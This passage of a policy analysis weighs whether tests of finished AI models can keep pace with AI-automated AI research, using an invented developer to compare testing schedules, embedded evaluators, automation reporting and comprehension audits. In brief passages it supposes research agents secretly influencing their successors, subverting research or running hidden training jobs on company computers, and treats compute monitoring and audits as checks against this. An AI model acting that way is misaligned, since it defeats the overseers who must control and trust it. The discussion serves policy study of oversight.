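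Suppose Northfield is six points ahead of its closest rival and both improve by 12 points a year, so its lead is six months. If only Northfield doubles its pace, it will be 18 points ahead a year later, and the rival will need another 18 months to reach the level Northfield has at that point. Northfield's model gets the same score on a biological or cyber test whether five competitors have an equally good model or none do.

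A company with a lead could gain great economic or political power through work that no test treats as dangerous. This is a problem for the downstream reply that a lead harms people only if someone uses it against them, for instance through cyberattacks or weapons, which developers already test for. Even when a test does find a worrying ability, the safeguards that follow mostly prevent customers from misusing the model and outsiders from stealing it. They don't necessarily prevent a company's leaders, or a government with power over them, from using a version without safeguards.

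A more convincing reply is that leads may stay short. Epoch AI estimates that frontier abilities become widely available in less than a year, which suggests that leads have been fairly short so far. Naam estimates in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?* that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, although he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

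In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues also doubt that the danger is clear. They find empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation but are less sure how much it would accelerate capabilities or create severe risks. They want to extend America's lead over China, partly to have more time to manage those risks. They see an American lead as a form of protection, though people in other countries might see it differently.

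Whether a lead is harmful depends on who has it and what limits them, so no test of a model can settle the question. There is evidence that Anthropic has sped up, but the claim that this will give it a decisive lead is speculative. Governments could still examine the size of leads and the checks on company leaders without first deciding whether the leads are dangerous.

### Methods that leak

Keeping research secret protects a lead, but a different danger arises if the research is stolen. Clymer and colleagues worry that thieves could use stolen AI software to build more powerful systems without recruiting skilled researchers, because AI agents would do the research. A stolen system could also keep improving.

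If someone stole Heron at a score of 55 and improved it at Northfield's original pace of one point a month, it would reach the danger level of 60 in five months. A thief with less computation would take longer. Northfield's assessment would correctly describe the model as it was when stolen but not what it might become, and nobody would have to put safeguards on the improved version.

Dangerous abilities can also spread without theft. Lermen cites a 2026 study by Kaunismaa and colleagues, who trained open models on a more advanced model's answers to chemistry questions. The open models acquired dangerous chemistry abilities even though the advanced model had safeguards. The experiment suggests that a developer's safeguards may not stop its model's abilities from spreading to other models, but it doesn't show that automated research makes such spread more likely.

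A supporter of the downstream approach can reply that developers already protect the weights of dangerous models, and that anyone who builds a new one should have to test it. These measures work for companies that obey the law and fall within its scope, but they won't stop a criminal group and may not protect research methods. For example, Northfield's agents could discover a much cheaper way to train models while Heron still scored too low to trigger extra security.

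A better test could close part of this gap by measuring what a model can help people build. Clymer and colleagues propose a threshold for agents that could quickly reach catastrophic capabilities with little computation and help from only a few people with general technical skills. Testers could approximate this by giving a small team a model and limited computation, then assessing the best system the team built. The trial would still miss a method that left the company in a document or an employee's memory.

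Clymer and colleagues are highly uncertain whether such rapid improvement will happen, and they think their threshold may never be crossed. They also think wider access could have benefits, including stronger defences and less concentrated power. Stricter secrecy could prevent methods from leaking but make a decisive lead more likely, so a regulator has to consider both problems together.

### Less time for defenders

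The timing claim, as Northfield's case presented it, was about whether a developer could finish its own safeguards. Other people also need time to prepare before attackers get an equally capable model without safeguards. Suppose 1,000 organisations use software with a serious flaw and 100 of them repair it each month. Attackers get a model that can exploit the flaw after either eight months or four:

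After eight months: 1,000 − 8 × 100 = 200 organisations still exposed

After four months: 1,000 − 4 × 100 = 600 organisations still exposed

The model gets the same score on a cyber assessment in both cases, but the earlier arrival puts three times as many organisations at risk. Clymer and colleagues call this problem "adaptation lag". It applies to more than software. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, argues in Transformer that going slowly matters most while AI's most extreme risks are emerging.

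Supporters of the downstream approach can reply, as they can about a developer's own safeguards, that AI will speed up repairs too. If the repair rate also doubled, only 200 organisations would be exposed after four months, and the earlier arrival would have made no difference. Chan and colleagues point out that faster progress could even prompt governments to act sooner, but also that people and institutions may not speed up with AI. An AI system can write a repair in minutes, while a hospital may need weeks to test and install it.

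Lermen gives another reason to expect defences to fall behind. Capability research often has a clear score, since a program either passes its tests or fails. Scoring whether a model is honest or will accept correction is much harder, so automated researchers may improve capabilities faster than safety. He accepts that some safety fields have benchmarks. The imbalance is plausible, but its size is unknown.

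He also argues that automated research differs from earlier progress because AI ability becomes an input to its own growth. In his simplest model,

dC/dt = k × C, so C(t) = C₀ × e^(kt)

where C is the AI system's research ability, C₀ its starting value, t the time, and k a constant. Each doubling takes the same time, ln 2 / k, so this model alone doesn't imply that the warning before each doubling keeps shrinking. That would require k to rise, for example because AI systems took over more of the work. Slow experiments or shortages of data and chips could also hold progress back, and the model leaves these out.

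Even without a runaway loop, a one-off doubling of pace could halve the time defenders have before the software flaw becomes dangerous.

Recent attacks are consistent with this worry but don't prove it. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* says the figure covers attacks reported to the National Cyber Security Centre, so better reporting could explain part of the rise. The count also doesn't measure how much damage defenders would have avoided with more time. AISI wrote in its letter to Burnham that capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them,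 but that this remained "highly uncertain".

A threshold based on harm could partly account for the defenders' position. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold already depends on how much expected harm a model adds, so assessors could judge that a model is more dangerous when 600 organisations are exposed than when 200 are. They would need current information about defences as well as the model's score, and would have to update their judgement as repairs progressed.

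### Which harms better tests could cover

An ordinary assessment of a finished model would not reliably detect any of the five harms, but a broader assessment could detect some of them.

| Harm | Could a better domain test cover it? | Process or pace | Evidence or reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents influence successors | Mostly, if testers also examine the research and its monitoring | Process | Evidence of broad access and unauthorised behaviour; reasoning about hidden influence |
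| Staff lose understanding | No, because assessors would have to examine people | Process | Some evidence of weaker review; reasoning about its effect on assessments |
| One company or state gains a decisive lead | No | Pace, and who controls the research | Mostly reasoning |
| Methods leak or spread | Partly, by testing what a model can help build | Process, with pace affecting the consequences | Experimental evidence of abilities spreading; reasoning about stolen research systems |
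| Defenders have less time | Partly, if thresholds take account of current defences | Pace | Evidence of faster progress at Anthropic; reasoning about the extra damage |

People also disagree about what the existing evidence means. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, reports that some observers see an early feedback loop in a use of AI that others consider fairly mundane.

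The harm claim is stronger than the list of cases might suggest. If agents tamper with a successor or a method leaks, the damage still comes from the resulting dangerous system. Lost understanding makes that system harder to detect, and faster progress leaves less time to prepare for it. Those are serious problems for the detection and timing claims, but they don't show that research is harmful by itself.

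A decisive lead is the clearest challenge to the coverage claim, because a model could pass every test and still give its owner too much power. A supporter could add concentrated power to the list of risk domains, but assessors would then have to examine the company and its rivals. Ball's rule that people must keep real control over AI development would help only partly, since those people might misuse the lead.

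## Which changes would let downstream assessment keep up?

Developers could test more often, act earlier on the results, and let outsiders see enough of the research to judge what the tests have missed. These changes could improve detection and timing. Most weaknesses of the downstream approach concern one or the other, apart from the fact that no test of a model can show whether its owner has too much power.

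### Testing after a set amount of progress

A developer could test whenever its best model, released or not, has improved by a set amount, instead of waiting for a release. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training at least three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Tests tied to releases could therefore miss several models in a row.

Northfield, the invented developer, could test after every two points of progress in biology instead of every two months. At its original pace of one point a month, the schedules match. If the pace doubles, Northfield would test every month under the points schedule, whereas the calendar schedule would allow four points of progress between tests. Testing by points supports the timing claim and helps detection, because the latest results then come from a model close to the one in use.

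Northfield can decide when to measure the score by running cheap automated questions on every new version and starting the expensive trials only when the results rise. The number of assessments still grows with the pace of progress, from six a year to 12 if the pace doubles. At 12 a year, a two-month laboratory trial would be only half finished when the next was due. A new model might also score eight points higher than the last one, in which case Northfield could test at two-point steps only by testing unfinished versions during training.

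Early frameworks from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all included schedules of this kind, based on effective compute, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since moved away from them. Clymer and colleagues suggest continuous evaluations of internal models, so that governments can see risks as they emerge. The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill before Congress, contains a weaker version. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), it would require developers to explain how they review risk assessments before using a model internally, and to send the Department of Commerce regular summaries of the risks from internal use. A company could meet both requirements while still testing at fixed time intervals.

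### Wider margins and earlier warnings

More frequent tests shorten only part of the delay, because Northfield's safeguards still take four months and its models keep improving in the meantime. By the earlier formula for unassessed progress, the margin between the alert and the danger level has to be at least

m = g + v × s

where g is the progress between tests in points, v the pace in points a month, and s the months that safeguards take. Northfield's danger level is 60. The table shows how far below that it would have to set the alert at different speeds. The 1.4 comes from Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, who reports that METR's estimate for Anthropic falls to that figure when the analysis includes other companies' models.

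| Pace compared with Northfield's original | Margin if it tests every two months | Margin if it tests every two points | Alert level if it tests every two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6 | 6 | 54 |
| 1.4 times | 8.4 | 7.6 | 52.4 |
| 1.9 times | 11.4 | 9.6 | 50.4 |
| 3 times | 18 | 14 | 46 |

Testing by points helps, but the margin still has to grow by four points for every extra point of monthly progress. Northfield could reduce that growth by preparing safeguards before any alert. If it then needed only two months after an alert to finish them, the margin required at 1.9 times the original pace would be 2 + 1.9 × 2, or 5.8 points, which is within the original six. Finishing safeguards faster can therefore help as much as an earlier alert.

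A wide margin supports the timing claim, but it also means restricting models that are not yet dangerous. Suppose Northfield sets its alert at 46 to prepare for a tripled pace, but the pace never changes. Its safeguards would be ready by the time its best model reached 52, eight months before the danger level. Biologists with legitimate questions could face unnecessary refusals during those months. The calculation also assumes that the danger level is known, which is not the case in biology.

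Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research is a margin of this kind, and METR thought the company's July models had plausibly crossed it. OpenAI gets a similar effect by applying safeguards when it can't rule out that a model is dangerous.

An alert on a single score gives only one warning, whereas Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes a series of them. Apollo defines a precursory capability as a smaller skill that a model needs before it can do something dangerous. To take over a company's network, for example, a model might have to find a way in, steal a password and then move between machines. If it can already do the first two, its developer knows that only one skill is missing. Apollo arranges these skills in zones leading towards a red line, and a company could attach a safeguard to each zone.

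Apollo also wants developers to tell government AI institutes about a precursory capability as soon as they find it, before they release the model. The institutes would then warn each other. This could give hospitals and software companies, as well as the developer, more time to prepare. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice already have to define tiers of capability, including one that their models haven't reached, and could build on those. Apollo suggested that the Frontier Model Forum should lead developers towards a common list.

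Testing for precursory capabilities, the skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous, gives a developer earlier warning of the danger but doesn't delay it. It is also hard to know which skills are necessary. A model that can't steal a password might get in through a software flaw instead, so lacking the first skill wouldn't make it safe. Faster research also shortens the time between warnings. If the last three skills normally arrive two months apart, doubling the pace of research brings them one month apart.

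### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would embed outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Dean Ball also supports the idea. An evaluator who works alongside the staff can ask what went into a new model and learn of a worrying result before anyone writes it up. This helps with detection and timing, and it may also help with coverage, because an evaluator could notice a danger that no existing test measures.

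Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture therefore seems to fall short of the standard in an open letter from a group of evaluators, who argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

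METR's arrangement is more independent. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR researchers had received company computers, office space and internal tools similar to those of its own risk staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish and can require redactions only in narrow categories that it set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

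These terms are better than those of METR's separate eleven-week assessment, which METR says gave Anthropic the right to redact any non-public information. It isn't clear that the new terms would have prevented the redactions Anthropic made. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture among the protected categories, and an explanation of why research sped up could easily involve architecture.

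If Anthropic's agents found a much more efficient design, the limit on architecture details might also keep METR's staff from seeing it, even though the design could make a small model dangerous. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, if the stakes are high enough. The fear is reasonable, but Anthropic decides when the stakes are high enough.

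Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell, a security specialist who thinks the comparison works against the company because large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice. In his view, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." They would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and faster research will produce more of them. Bank examiners also work for a regulator, whereas METR can only publish its findings.

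Biology may need this access most, because outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's expert trials. Yet SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is on the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers. SecureBio carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. METR is the only evaluator on the top tier so far.

A government could provide its own evaluators. In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI for the government. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it place staff inside frontier companies. With public funding, the evaluators wouldn't depend on the companies for money, though they would still need the expertise to understand research that changes every few weeks.

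### Reporting how much of the research AI does

Evaluators at one company can't tell a government whether the whole industry is speeding up. In their March 2026 paper on measuring automation, Chan and colleagues propose that companies track figures such as:

- how staff divide their time between tasks;
- what AI systems have permission to do;
- how often AI systems make or influence high-stakes decisions;
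- how often they subvert the research;
- how the company divides its computation between uses;
- what share of research spending goes to capital, such as computing equipment, instead of people.

No single figure is reliable. If Northfield's agents make more of the important decisions, that might be harmless or even an improvement, but Northfield has good reason to worry if reviewers also find more defects in the agents' work. Some figures are much easier to collect than others. A company can count its researchers in an afternoon, but finding out why reviewers missed past defects takes far more work. Staff surveys are also easy to run, though METR found that Anthropic's provided little evidence about overall risk.

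These figures mainly support the timing claim, because a company or government that sees automation rising could widen its margins before faster progress shows up in test scores. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, however, calls the figures lagging measures. They also don't detect dangerous models, and nobody has established what value of any figure should lead to action.

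People also disagree about who should see the results. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments build systems for confidential reporting, perhaps with totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide the most important case, in which one company speeds up sharply. If one of three equally large companies doubles its pace and the other two don't change, the average rises by only a third.

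IFP would rather have companies publish the figures. It argues that leading companies in the US and China already understand most of the general technical measures, and that the public interest in each company's automation outweighs its commercial concerns. Sam McCandlish defends Anthropic's redactions because he fears giving competitors a roadmap. The two views conflict less than they seem to, since Northfield could report that agents direct 40% of its experiments without revealing what any experiment found.

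IFP would limit legal duties to risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how a model should behave, and would not legally require companies to publish these figures. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish some measures voluntarily. But Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much research AI systems do, how much computation their experiments use, or how much AI-generated ideas improve models.

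The AI Incident Reporting Act, an American bill that IFP describes, would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can materially speed up or automate AI research. This would apply even if the model were not good at biology or cyberattacks.

### Auditing what people understand

None of these figures measures whether staff understand the research. *Comprehension Audits* proposes testing this with something like an oral examination. An auditor chooses a piece of work, such as a new training method or a completed experiment, and gives the people responsible too little notice to catch up on it. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, they explain without AI help how it works, why they chose that design and how it can fail. At least one person must be able to answer on each important point. Nobody has to explain a model's internal workings better than the field as a whole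 can.

If the group fails, it pauses the work. The company also holds back any system that depends on that work, even from internal use, until the group shows that it understands. After repeated failures, the team would lose its authority to release anything, and the company might have to withdraw earlier releases. To encourage honesty, failures would not count against anyone in performance reviews.

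Auditors can't examine everything, so the proposal relies on samples. If they choose at random and a share f of the research would fail, the chance that n audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a quarter of the research is failing, 17 audits in three months would have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure. The number of audits needed is about the same for 10,000 experiments as for 1,000. This partly answers Krell's objection to small teams, because six people can detect a widespread loss of understanding even though they can't read everything.

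Random audits would probably miss a rare failure. If only 1% of the research would fail, 17 random audits have about a 16% chance of finding any of it, and the one experiment nobody understands could be the important one. The paper therefore also proposes letting auditors pick work that looks risky, such as code that people hardly commented on.

The audits support the detection claim, because staff who knew about the virology missing from Heron's training data would have tested for it. The audits also make it harder for an agent to alter a successor unnoticed. But people can understand a system fully and still build something dangerous, so audits don't replace tests of the model.

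Audits of human understanding could be burdensome. Auditors need expert knowledge, long preparation and access to the company's code. A useful method might also have to wait because nobody on the team can explain why it works. According to the paper, no known published safety regime for frontier AI requires proof of human understanding before work can continue. The paper suggests that the evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit could carry out the audits.

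### What direct rules would add

Clymer and colleagues propose four minimum safeguards for companies that automate their research:

- Staff thoroughly understand how the company trains and tests its models and why it believes they are safe.
- The company can detect agents that seriously misuse its computation.
- It quickly tells its government about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from faster research.
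- It protects its AI software against theft by outsiders, employees and AI systems.

Companies should have the understanding and monitoring in place by the time agents automate most internal research. Clymer and colleagues define that as the point where a company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half of its engineers and researchers. If output is roughly proportional to staff, agents reach that point once they double everyone's productivity. METR's July estimates put the productivity gain from eight times as much code at a factor of 2.3 to 2.9, which would already take a company past it.

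The disclosure and security safeguards have a different deadline, the point where agents can dramatically speed up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. Clymer and colleagues describe both points as communication tools rather than triggers, so a legislature would have to turn them into rules. They also warned in 2025 that most of the safety practices need more than two years of preparation, so a company that starts preparing only after a high score in biology would probably be too late.

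The five repairs would make much of this list redundant. Comprehension audits would check what staff know, and frequent assessments of internal models would give governments most of the warning they need. Two additions would still be useful. Only monitoring of the computation, not ordinary tests of Heron, would reveal whether Northfield's agents are running a secret training job on its computers. The security safeguard would protect a powerful research method while every model was still below its alert.

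IFP's plan addresses the pace of automated AI development, which none of the repairs changes. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing this development. IFP considers "pacing" too vague and proposes a conditional version. CAISI would work with companies and other experts to develop guidelines on which automated research is likely to create severe risks and at what threshold. If a company crossed the threshold, incentives would encourage it to move staff and computation towards safety research, stronger public defences or wider use of existing AI.

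IFP gives no figures for the thresholds or for how much a company should move, so an invented case has to show the effect. Northfield's pace has doubled to two points a month, and it tests every two points, so it needs a margin of 10. It now moves 30% of its research labour and computation to other work. Under the model that Tadepalli used, progress falls by 30% too, to 1.4 points a month, and the necessary margin falls to 7.6. If the extra safety staff also cut the safeguard work from four months to three, Northfield needs

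2 + 1.4 × 3 = 6.2 points

This is close to its original six-point margin, at 1.4 times its original pace. The direct rule helps here by both slowing the approach of danger and speeding up the defence.

*Comprehension Audits* cites a blunter 2026 proposal by Lifland and colleagues to cap the computation that companies use in capabilities research and require them to wait before using a new model for AI research. The wait would give testers time to test a model before it helps build its successor. It would also keep the best model from safety researchers, unless the rule exempted them.

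A cap on automation would stop automated safety research along with everything else, and the loss could be large. IFP cites an open problem in AI safety on which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time achieved 23%. IFP's plan would try to encourage such work, but someone would have to decide which research counts as safety research. A better method for training models to follow instructions makes them both safer and more useful, so companies would have a strong incentive to label their ordinary research as safety work.

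IFP takes seriously the risk that slower research could also delay new medicines and economic growth, and it does not argue that current automation justifies redirecting anyone's resources. It finds limited evidence on whether automation has sped up gains in AI capabilities so far. Anthropic's benchmarks suggest a faster trend, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. IFP warns that rules enforced only in the US could put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones, and that a reliable international agreement would probably need better ways to verify what each side is doing. Its best argument for preparing now is that an alarmed public might otherwise demand something cruder, such as a ban on data centres.

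### Which repairs are still downstream?

The earlier test for company policies and laws, whether automating research creates a duty by itself, separates the proposals fairly well.

| Change | Claims it mainly supports | What creates the duty | Still downstream? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test after set progress | Timing, detection | A more capable model | Yes |
| Wider margins and precursory capabilities | Timing | A score or skill in a risk domain | Yes |
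| Evaluators inside companies | Detection, timing, some coverage | Being a frontier developer | Yes, if they only observe |
| Compulsory reports on automation | Timing | The use of AI in research | No, though the duty is light |
| Comprehension audits | Detection | Research that staff may not understand | No |
| Clymer and colleagues' safeguards | Detection, timing | Extensive automation or much faster progress | No |
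| IFP's redirection of resources | Timing | Automated research above a risk threshold | No |

Evaluators are the least clear case. They see the research directly, but a company has the same duty to admit them whether people or agents do the work, and their findings alone don't stop a project. That would change if a regulator let evaluators halt a project because agents were running it without real supervision.

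Reports on automation fit the downstream approach as long as they are voluntary, because a company can treat them as information for setting its margins. A law that required them would regulate automation directly, even if it never limited any research. Comprehension audits go much further because, although they apply to research by people as well as by AI systems, they can stop a project whose models have passed every biological, cyber and autonomy test. Accepting them means accepting that governments or companies should govern how AI research happens as well as what it produces.
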